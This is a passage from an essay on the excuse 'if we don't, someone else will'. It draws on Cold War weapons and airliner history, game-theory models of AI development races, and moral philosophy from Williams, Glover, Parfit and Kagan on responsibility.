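Twenty years later the United States did stop without waiting for its rival. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced all use of germ weapons, limited research to defence and asked the military how to dispose of its stocks. He also backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then. He hoped other nations would follow, but his decision didn't depend on it.

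These weapons were ready for use. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the army had worked for 25 years on an arsenal that included anthrax and botulinum toxin, and had filled bomblets and spray tanks with them.

American officials believed that the Soviet Union could wage germ warfare too, but they knew little about its programme. They thought they could do without germ weapons because they could answer any germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germ weapons also worked slowly and depended on the weather. Because germ weapons were cheap, poorer countries might learn from an American arsenal how to threaten the United States.

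In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no system of inspections. It then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on diseases including plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

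The United States seems to have lost very little by ending its germ weapons program. Stocks of anthrax couldn't have protected anyone from a Soviet anthrax attack, but vaccines might have, and Nixon had kept vaccine research going. The nuclear deterrent remained, and the Soviet Union never attacked. Nobody can rule out that an American germ arsenal would have strengthened that deterrent, but there is no sign that the Soviet Union gained any influence from its own germ weapons, whose existence it denied.

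The American halt also did some good, even though the Soviet Union cheated. The Soviet Union would probably have made its anthrax whether or not the Americans made theirs, whereas a rival's coal can replace ours in the same power station. The halt therefore left the world with one large programme instead of two, and fewer places where the next leak could happen.

Nixon's example didn't persuade decision-makers in Moscow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

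### Supersonic airliners

The rivals' progress on supersonic airliners was public. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968 and the British and French Concorde two months later, while Boeing had yet to finish a prototype. Supporters of the American project feared that the country would lose aircraft sales and jobs. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon also appealed to the nation's tradition of technological leadership. Opponents objected to the sonic booms, the possible damage to the atmosphere and the cost to taxpayers.

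In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 204 to remove $134 million for two supersonic airliner prototypes (League of Conservation Voters, *SST I*, 1971). The Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. Two months later it voted 58 to 37 against reviving the project (The Press, *S.S.T. VOTE*, 1971).

Both rival projects continued and lost money. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. British Airways eventually made a profit on its Concorde flights, having paid very little for most of the planes, but the two governments never recovered what they had spent on development. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months, on one route. Boeing laid off thousands of workers when its supersonic project ended, but it later sold more than 1,500 of its slower, larger 747s.

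Congress was partly lucky, because it couldn't have known that the price of oil would soon quadruple, and supersonic aircraft burn a great deal of fuel. But Americans also helped make Concorde a failure. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, and later that year the American government banned civil supersonic flights over land. A country that is also one of the biggest customers has some power over how much a rival gains by going first.

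### How the premises did, and how far the cases generalise

The table lists scores for the substitution and comparison premises. Scores for the comparison premise are based on American interests, because advocates of building mostly appealed to those interests.

| Technology | Substitution premise: would the rival have built it anyway? | Comparison premise: would the United States have been worse off? |
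|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | No, Germany had given up in 1942 | Yes, very much, if Germany had built one |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes, in 1955 or a few years later | Probably not by much, if York's dates are roughly right |
| Germ weapons | Yes, the Soviet Union expanded its programme | No clear sign of it |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes, two were already flying | No, the builders lost money |

None of these cases clearly satisfies both premises, but four chosen cases can't show how often both hold. All four are American, and the United States was rich, well armed and hard to invade, so it could withstand falling behind in one technology. China's weak artillery in the Opium War would get a very different score. Nobody has the list needed to calculate a base rate, which would have to include every occasion when somebody considered holding back while a rival might go ahead.

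Longer lists of technologies that people held back don't provide a base rate either. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering, among others. She also cites vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She includes nuclear and biological weapons, but adds that they may not be useful.

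Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has looked more closely at some of these examples. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers have investigated and eleven plausible ones that they have not. The three are geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa writes that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. But he mainly doubts that any single company or government could have collected these gains. For example, earlier vaccines would have saved many lives in the Covid pandemic, but would not necessarily have earned Pfizer much more money. He also warns that governments may secretly do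 what others condemn, and gives Soviet germ weapons as the best example.

The collection can't show how common restraint is, because its compilers searched specifically for examples of it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that they find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. They may also miss technologies that people dropped so early that hardly anyone remembers them.

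Most of these technologies also wouldn't give a rival much power over those who refuse them. Italy closed its nuclear power stations and buys electricity from France, which costs it money but doesn't put it at risk of conquest. The collection is therefore good evidence against Ellul's claim that people adopt the more efficient technique automatically, but weaker evidence about what happens when people fear a rival. Genetically modifying humans is closer to that situation. Grace thinks it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, even without an explicit agreement between countries. But any advantage would take about twenty years to appear, because the children would have to grow up first, and a government that saw a rival trying it would have most of that time to respond.

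## What follows if others will: the kinds of game

Some Americans correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb and germ weapons. But what the United States should do also depended on how much it would lose by holding back while the Soviet Union went ahead, and on whether it would rather be the only country with such a weapon or have no country own one.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, makes these questions precise. Suppose two sides each decide whether to build a technology or refrain. A side's payoff is a number representing how good it considers the outcome. Let a be its payoff when both refrain, b when it builds alone, c when it refrains alone, and d when both build. Whether "others will" is a reason to build depends on how these four numbers rank.

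### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, b > a > d > c. Each cell of the table gives our payoff first and theirs second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | They refrain | They build |
|---|---|---|
| We refrain | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We build | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Building gets us 4 instead of 3 if they refrain, and 2 instead of 0 if they build. We should build either way, so the prediction that they will build doesn't change what we should do. Schelling's hockey players are in the same position, since each would leave his helmet off even if he knew that everyone else would wear one.

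In an assurance game, a > b and d > c. Other writers call it a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

| Assurance game | They refrain | They build |
|---|---|---|
| We refrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| We build | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, we should refrain if they refrain and build if they build, so what we should do depends on whether they will build. People who say "we'd rather not, but they will" are describing this game, and they should want to find out whether their prediction is true.

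The chicken game takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Its payoffs are ordered b > a > c > d.

| Chicken game | They refrain | They build |
|---|---|---|
| We refrain | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| We build | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the game of chicken, a driver who is certain that the other car won't swerve has a strong reason to swerve. When competition over a technology has this structure, expecting others to build it is a reason not to. Boeing would have been in this position if the market for supersonic airliners had had room for only one manufacturer. Each side also benefits from convincing the other that it will never give way, so a rival who claims to be unstoppable may be bluffing.

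Sometimes refraining is better whatever the rival does. Nixon's advisers seem to have seen germ weapons this way, since they thought the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

It helps to ask a developer, "Would you stop if you knew the others would?" A developer who would stop is in an assurance game, while one who wouldn't must have another reason to build besides the expectation that others will.

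### How sure we need to be

In an assurance game we rarely know what the other side will do. Let q be the probability, in our judgement, that it will refrain. On average, refraining gets us qa + (1 − q)c, and building gets us qb + (1 − q)d. Refraining is better when

q(a − b) > (1 − q)(d − c),

which rearranges to

q > (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

With the numbers in the table (a = 4, b = 3, d = 2, c = 0), the threshold is 2/3. If we think there is a 60% chance that they will refrain, we should build, even though we expect them to refrain and our best outcome is that nobody builds. The threshold is high because we end up 2 worse off if we refrain and they build, but only 1 worse off if we build and they refrain, compared with making the other choice.

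*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, is an assurance game. In its illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, building alone 2, mutual building 1 and refraining alone 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by refraining if the chance that its rival also refrains is above 1/9, so it could think its rival 85% likely to build and still do better by refraining.

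In another of their examples, a state races even though it would prefer that nobody did. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It builds because 10% is less than 20%. By the formula, holding back would be the better choice only if the United States were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too, and it is only 80% sure.

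This example treats the 20% as fixed. If China would be less likely to build once it saw the Americans hold back, the United States should use that lower figure.

### Which game is the AI race?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Work on safety slows the growth of capability, so a country that pauses loses security if its rival keeps racing. Both countries therefore end up with less safety than would be best for them together.

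That conclusion depends heavily on the formula having no term for a catastrophe that would strike both countries. The stated reason for the omission is that the danger of defeat is immediate, while the danger of misaligned AI lies in the future. A government that cared only about relative capability would be in a prisoner's dilemma, but one that also feared its own AI might not be.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the catastrophe in. Suppose winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, losing it costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs each side D. Whoever gets there first loses control with probability r. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone gets (1 − r)W − rD on average, which is worse than 0 when

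r > W / (W + D).

Above that level of risk, each side prefers to refrain if the other does, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The threshold is a 10% risk if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post assumes that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. But two rivals in a hurry may well be more careless than one developer with no competitor, so the next table drops this assumption, with W = 10 and D = 90. When both sides build, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain from winning and the possible loss from losing cancel out, and only the risk of catastrophe affects the expected payoff.

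| Risk if one side builds | Risk if both build | a | b | c | d | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Assurance |
| 5% | 20% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −18 | Chicken |

Two officials could agree completely on how good winning would be and how bad losing or catastrophe would be, and still draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast about China. An official who thinks AI is fairly safe with a single developer but dangerous in a race should treat the forecast as a reason to stay out.

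The two sides may also face different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two countries, one ahead of the other, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Both race if they are nearly level and fear catastrophe less than defeat, but both pause if they fear catastrophe enough.

With a larger gap, the leader may pause while the laggard races. In this model, pausing slows a country down but doesn't remove it from the contest, so a country with a big lead can pause and still probably win. Such a leader can do better by pausing even when it correctly predicts that its rival will race. Doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence also make pausing more attractive, because neither country can be confident that a sprint would win.

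### Does racing show that racing pays?

AI companies and governments are plainly trying to move fast, but that doesn't prove that moving fast is in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates this with champions who play chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their strategy is a bad mistake, because the event isn't a chess tournament. Similarly, if several cities were each rushing to haul a huge wooden horse through their gates before their enemies could do the same, their haste wouldn't show whether the horses contained treasure or soldiers.

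Grace thinks the difference matters because people use the word "race" to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications hold only if going fast is each side's best move. Two laboratories building at full speed could be in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game where neither trusts the other, or a chicken game where each expects the other to give way.

In TIME, Grace listed some of the facts that would help settle the matter: how much safety a developer gains by going slower, how far its precautions protect everyone else, how much the danger rises when another developer speeds up, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

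But in an assurance game, a rival's decision to build gives us as much reason to build when it is foolish as when it is wise. If the neighbouring city drags in its horse and finds treasure, it will be richer and stronger than a city that left its horse outside. Grace's argument gives us reason to think someone could persuade the rival to stop, since stopping would be in its interest, but it doesn't show that we should stop before the rival has been persuaded.

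People who expect a decisive lead have a stronger reply, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind for good, so each country would be tempted to break a treaty and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence works because a country can own the bomb without using it, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If one country secretly built AGI and kept control of it, a rival that had not built AGI would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

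In the post's model, the 50% figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The formula W / (W + D) doesn't include how bad it is to lose, so a greater fear of losing can't turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Making the outcome of losing worse can, however, make trust much harder. In the assurance game in the table, where the payoff for losing is −10, a side should refrain if it is more than 44% sure that the other will. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, with a payoff of −90, it would have to be more than 80% sure. This supports Aschenbrenner and Ash's claim that the fear of secret building could wreck an agreement. Their argument is weaker if they mean that each side would want to build even if it knew the other wouldn't.

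### Better us than them

The comparison premise offers another reason to build, for a developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if our rivals win and 15% if we do. If we stay out, they will certainly build, so the risk is 30%. If we enter, we win with probability p, but our entry makes everyone hurry and adds x percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The risk then becomes

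15p + 30(1 − p) + x = 30 − 15p + x.

Entry helps only if x is less than 15p. If we have a one-in-three chance of winning, entry must add less than 5 points of risk. With a one-in-ten chance, the limit is 1.5 points. A developer can therefore be twice as safe as its rivals and still make the world more dangerous by competing with them.

A careful developer could make x negative, for example by discovering safety methods that its rivals adopt. But it could make x large by showing rivals what is possible or drawing more investors into the field. Nobody can measure x directly, and the people estimating it usually work for the developer that wants to enter.

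Developers also have to judge how careful they are. Suppose three developers join the race one after another, each believing that it is twice as safe as the others and that its entry adds 3 percentage points to the risk. If every competitor has an equal chance of winning, the newcomers' chances as they enter are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and all three calculate that entering will lower the risk. If none of them is actually safer than the original developer, the risk rises from 30% to 39%.

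A developer's safety and its chance of winning aren't independent either, because precautions take time. Suppose our developer skips some precautions, which raises its chance of winning from one in three to one in two but also raises its own risk from 15% to 25%. It is still safer than its rivals, but the case for its entry is weaker, because entering now helps only if x is below 2.5 points.

### Racing to the precipice

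*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which is based on the conflict between safety and speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

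Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

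s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its safety on its own, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

If μ is 2, two fully hostile teams (e = 1) take every precaution. With five such teams, the level of precaution, s, falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the five teams were half as hostile, the chance would be 20%. Disaster also becomes less likely as μ rises, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins.

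Surprisingly, information can increase the danger in this model. With two hostile teams and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. The leader lowers its safety level, s, to its lead divided by e, the point at which the second team no longer gains by undercutting it. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 1, s is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

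There are exceptions. If the teams aren't very hostile and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that took precautions.

Every team in the model races, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to enter. But an extra team raises the risk in most versions of the model, which is a reason to expect x to be positive in the "better us than them" calculation.

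### Luck, laggards and later models

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. They call a race decisive if a small lead is very likely to bring victory. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team can greatly improve its odds of winning by giving up a little safety.

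Public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is safer, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less. In a version of the race where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both countries take fewer precautions, because neither can make the world safe by being careful alone.

The most dangerous competitor may be one slightly behind the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model countries that choose in each period whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A country that is far behind has little to gain by taking risks, but a capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader may take them, so the shared risk can fall once it catches up.

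They also find that making a technology safer can backfire, because a country may respond by using a more powerful version it would otherwise have thought too dangerous, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. *The IAEA Solution*, a related paper, explores a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to race.

Some experimental evidence fits the idea that people who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices of unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on what had happened in earlier rounds. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't significantly predict unsafe choices once the researchers accounted for these factors. The analyses were exploratory and the race was artificial, so the results are suggestive at best,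 but they count against the assumption that only people who are generally reckless make unsafe choices in a race.

### Misreading a rival

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states can end up in a race that neither wants. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he observed that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, and the first state sees this as a new threat.

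Jervis had argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders make this worse by assuming their own peaceful intentions are obvious. If a rival arms anyway, they conclude it must be aggressive, because they can't imagine that it is afraid of them.

Suppose two governments are in the assurance game with a threshold of 2/3, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will refrain. Because 60% is below the threshold, both build. Each then takes the other's decision as proof of hostility and lowers its estimate to, say, 30%, which makes an agreement much harder to reach. But neither has learned much about what the other wants, because both a frightened rival and an aggressive one would have built.

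Jervis thought the dilemma was milder when defence was easier than attack, and when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in its rival's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so governments may disagree about who is ahead.

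Governments have misjudged who was ahead even when they only had to count missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped the United States would believe it was too far behind to compete. This bluff would have made sense in a chicken game, but the Americans built faster. The US Air Force had estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that it had four, while they had 40. They kept building even after learning this, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

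Fear of a rival isn't always a mistake. Jervis contrasted the spiral of fear before the First World War with the 1930s, when Britain and France made concessions to Hitler that encouraged him to demand more. Restraint can calm a frightened rival but embolden an aggressive one, so a government has to judge which kind it faces.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American rush to build it first could give China a reason to start racing.

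## Whether it matters who does the act

Suppose the forecast is right, and somebody else would do the same thing at the same time with equally bad results. Whether we may do it then depends on the permission premise, that an act is permissible if it leaves the outcome no worse. This premise comes naturally to consequentialists, who hold that an act is right if no available alternative would have led to a better outcome. Even they should add the condition that no third option is better than both doing the act and merely refraining.

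### George and the keener chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known test of the premise. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams (1973) describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

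Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge outcomes by how happy people are. Williams thinks they would say George should obviously take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

Williams thinks this answer is wrong because he rejects what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If George accepts this idea, he must set aside a conviction on which he may have built his life because another chemist wants the job. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what a person does and what he most deeply cares about. This objection does not depend on the guilt George would feel, which a utilitarian could call irrational if taking the job is best.

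Integrity doesn't always outweigh other considerations, though. In Williams's other case, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let the other nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams supposes Jim probably should, though he denies that this is obvious. Many more lives depend directly on Jim's choice than on George's, and the captives are begging him to accept. Williams gives no rule for deciding when such considerations outweigh integrity.

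Williams is clearer about who is responsible if Jim refuses. The captain would be lying if he told Jim, "You leave me with no alternative." The soldiers would still be choosing to shoot, just as a rival who builds a weapon after we refrain is still choosing to build it.

### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, defends the consequentialist side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He admits that the excuse at first seems to cover far too much, because someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer, but he doesn't think Williams has refuted it.

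Glover names the opposing view after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come into the world, "but not through me". Glover objects that people who follow this principle keep themselves morally pure while others probably suffer for it. He also distrusts feelings of revulsion as a guide. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel the same guilt about staying in bed on Sunday as a believer would.

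Glover also changes Jim's case so that only one captive's life is at stake. If Jim refuses to shoot the man, a soldier will shoot him instead. The Solzhenitsyn principle seems to imply that it would be worse for Jim to shoot, and Glover thinks this depends on a doubtful distinction between acts and omissions. But many people will think it would be worse, so the example may not help Glover much.

Glover finds consequentialist reasons for someone like George to refuse. George might find more useful research to do, while the other chemist might not look for any. George's refusal might also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job to slow the research down, he would have to deceive the people around him for years, and it is hard to keep such dishonesty out of the rest of one's life.

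These reasons depend on the circumstances. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might have none of them, and Glover says that in such a case we should accept the argument. He adds, partly as a joke, that we should sometimes keep quiet about having accepted it. The worry, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, is that people would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour by persuading themselves that it made no difference.

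Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't settle the matter either. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, says George should describe his act more fully and ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take them. The same research would then get done.

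### The bandits and the beans

Glover's most famous example concerns a different excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each steals one person's meal. The next week the bandits have moral qualms. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), and the villagers go hungry again.

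Glover says the bandits have confused two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses just as completely with 999 as with 500, so most single votes don't affect who wins. The beans have only a discrimination threshold, the smallest difference people can notice, and each stolen bean still reduces the meal a little. Glover therefore proposes a principle of divisibility. If a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. Each bandit has taken a hundred beans in all, so he has done as much harm as he did the week before.

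This answers the bandit who says his theft was too small to matter, but not the one who says someone else would have taken his place. Suppose another bandit is waiting outside the village, ready to replace anyone who stays at home. Each bandit's share of the theft is still one lunch, but the villagers would lose just as much if he refused to take part.

The English philosopher Derek Parfit showed why we shouldn't always judge an act by our share of what a group achieves. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners in a flooding shaft, whom four people can rescue by standing on a platform. I can join three others there, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own. If I go elsewhere, a fifth person will take my place. My share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, so judging by shares, I should join. But then the ten others die, whereas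 if I go elsewhere, all 110 people live. Here "if I don't, someone else will" is a good reason to leave the miners' rescue to others.

### Harm without a difference

Parfit says an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He adapted Glover's bandits into a case about a thousand torturers, each of whom used to hurt one victim severely. Now each presses a button that raises the current very slightly for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

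This principle also covers two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference individually, but together they killed him. The principle applies less easily to George, because if he takes the job, the other chemist does nothing. It fits better when several companies are all building a dangerous system than when one company is building it and another would do so only if the first didn't.

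The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks consequentialists don't need to appeal to groups. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers people who buy chickens from factory farms. He thinks the birds' suffering outweighs the buyers' pleasure in eating them. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A single purchase seems to make no difference to his orders, and most don't, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase hers will be has a 1/25 chance of causing that order, so on average her purchase adds one chicken to his orders. Kagan argues that every case of this type has such triggers, including pollution that spreads so thinly that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any factory.

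Julia Nefsky replied the same year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. She argues that some cases have no trigger, because there may be no precise point at which things get worse. Just as pulling out one hair never makes a man bald, perhaps one press of a torturer's button never makes a victim's pain worse. Kagan points out that if we kept asking a victim how he felt, he would have to change his answer at some point. Nefsky answers that his report could change without any change in how the pain felt.

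*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialists by arguing that philosophers have misdescribed these cases. Either many acts each do a very small harm or a few do a large one, and the expected harm of each act is about the same either way. Nye also argues that the expected-consequences approach can handle a lack of precise facts. This seems right for most real pollution, but the expected harm of an act can be much less than an equal share of the total. If the butcher usually throws away a few unsold chickens, the chance that one purchase triggers an order may be much less than 1/25.

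Kagan's method weakens the excuse when replacement is only probable, as in the earlier calculation about a careless rival. Even if there is a 90% chance that someone else would do exactly the same work as George, his refusal prevents a tenth of the harm on average, though it would prevent none if replacement were certain.

### Whiff and Poof

Even people who all want the best outcome can fail to reach it if they take each other's behaviour as given. The American legal scholar Donald Regan illustrates this in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) with two people called Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The numbers in the table are the total good for everybody, so neither has anything to gain at the other's expense.

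| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If Poof doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't either, since 6 is better than 0. The same is true for Poof. So if neither pushes, each has done the best it can given what the other did, yet they get 6 when they could have had 10 by both pushing. Two developers who each refuse to stop alone may be in the same position.

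Regan calls his remedy co-operative utilitarianism. As *Co-operative Utilitarianism* quotes him, each person should first identify the others who are "willing and able to co-operate" in producing the best consequences. They should then do their part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they should push, but if Poof isn't, Whiff should settle for 6.

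So Regan asks people to find out whether a sacrifice would be futile, and doesn't ask them to make it if it would be. A developer that has never tried to learn whether its rivals would stop too has skipped the first step. When Whiff can't be certain whether Poof will push, he can work out a threshold as in the assurance game, and should push if he is more than 37.5% sure that Poof will.

### The gunman's excuse

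Many people believe that some acts are wrong even if refusing would save nobody. Philosophers call a moral rule against such acts a constraint. It usually depends on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. For example, if I shoot a man, I have killed him, but if I refuse and somebody else shoots him, I have at most failed to save him.

Suppose a gunman kills a man and then says, truthfully, that a second gunman was about to shoot the same man. A strict consequentialist must accept that, if nothing else changed, the shot made the outcome no worse. She can still want the gunman in prison, because otherwise a gang could escape punishment by sending two killers. But this explains only why we should punish him, not why he did wrong. Someone who accepts a constraint against murder can say that he did wrong because he murdered a man, and that the second gunman is irrelevant.

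Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting hundreds of unarmed prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995. He said he had refused at first and been told to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. In 1997 the appeal judges of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled, by three to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenters, thought duress could be a defence if the victims would have died anyway and there was a serious threat to the soldier's own life. So even he didn't think it was enough that someone else would have done the killing.

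The excuse is even weaker if the substitute would have harmed somebody else. In the OpenMind example, if a rival would have mistreated a different emulated mind, Emma can complain that OpenMind would have spared her by refraining, even though total suffering would have been the same.

Constraints are harder to apply when an act only contributes to harm or creates a risk of it. Budolfson argues that existing constraint-based theories also have difficulty with cases where one person's act makes no difference. He suggests that the strength of our reason against an act depends partly on how essential harm is to it. A murder can't succeed without harm, but an AI company can achieve its goals without a catastrophe. Anyone applying a constraint to the company therefore has to say how much risk it may impose on people without their consent.

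### The prison doctor

People can also be responsible for harm by joining those who do it. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds that we are accountable for what a group does when we intentionally take part in it, whether or not our own part makes a difference. In one of his examples, so many aircraft bombed Dresden in 1945 that the city would have burned even if any one crew had been absent, but the crews knowingly took part in burning it. George would likewise be joining the laboratory's project, so he would share responsibility for its weapons even if he slowed the work down.

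Katz doubts that buying a company's product amounts to joining a group action, but thinks a purchase can still help cause a harm that would have happened anyway. In the same way, the first gunman's bullet caused the death even though a second bullet would otherwise have done so.

Suppose a doctor is offered a post in a prison where interrogators need a doctor's signature before they torture a prisoner. The other candidate would sign for 50 prisoners a month. The first doctor thinks she could refuse 20 of them without losing the job, so she would sign for 30. A consequentialist would probably tell her to accept, unless her reputation would help the prison to carry on. Someone who believes in a constraint against torture would let her treat wounds but not sign, because her signature authorises the torture of a particular person.

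On Kutz's view, she would be complicit if she knowingly did her part in the interrogations, no matter how many prisoners she saved. But Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that it can be right on balance to be complicit in wrongdoing, although the complicity still counts against the act.

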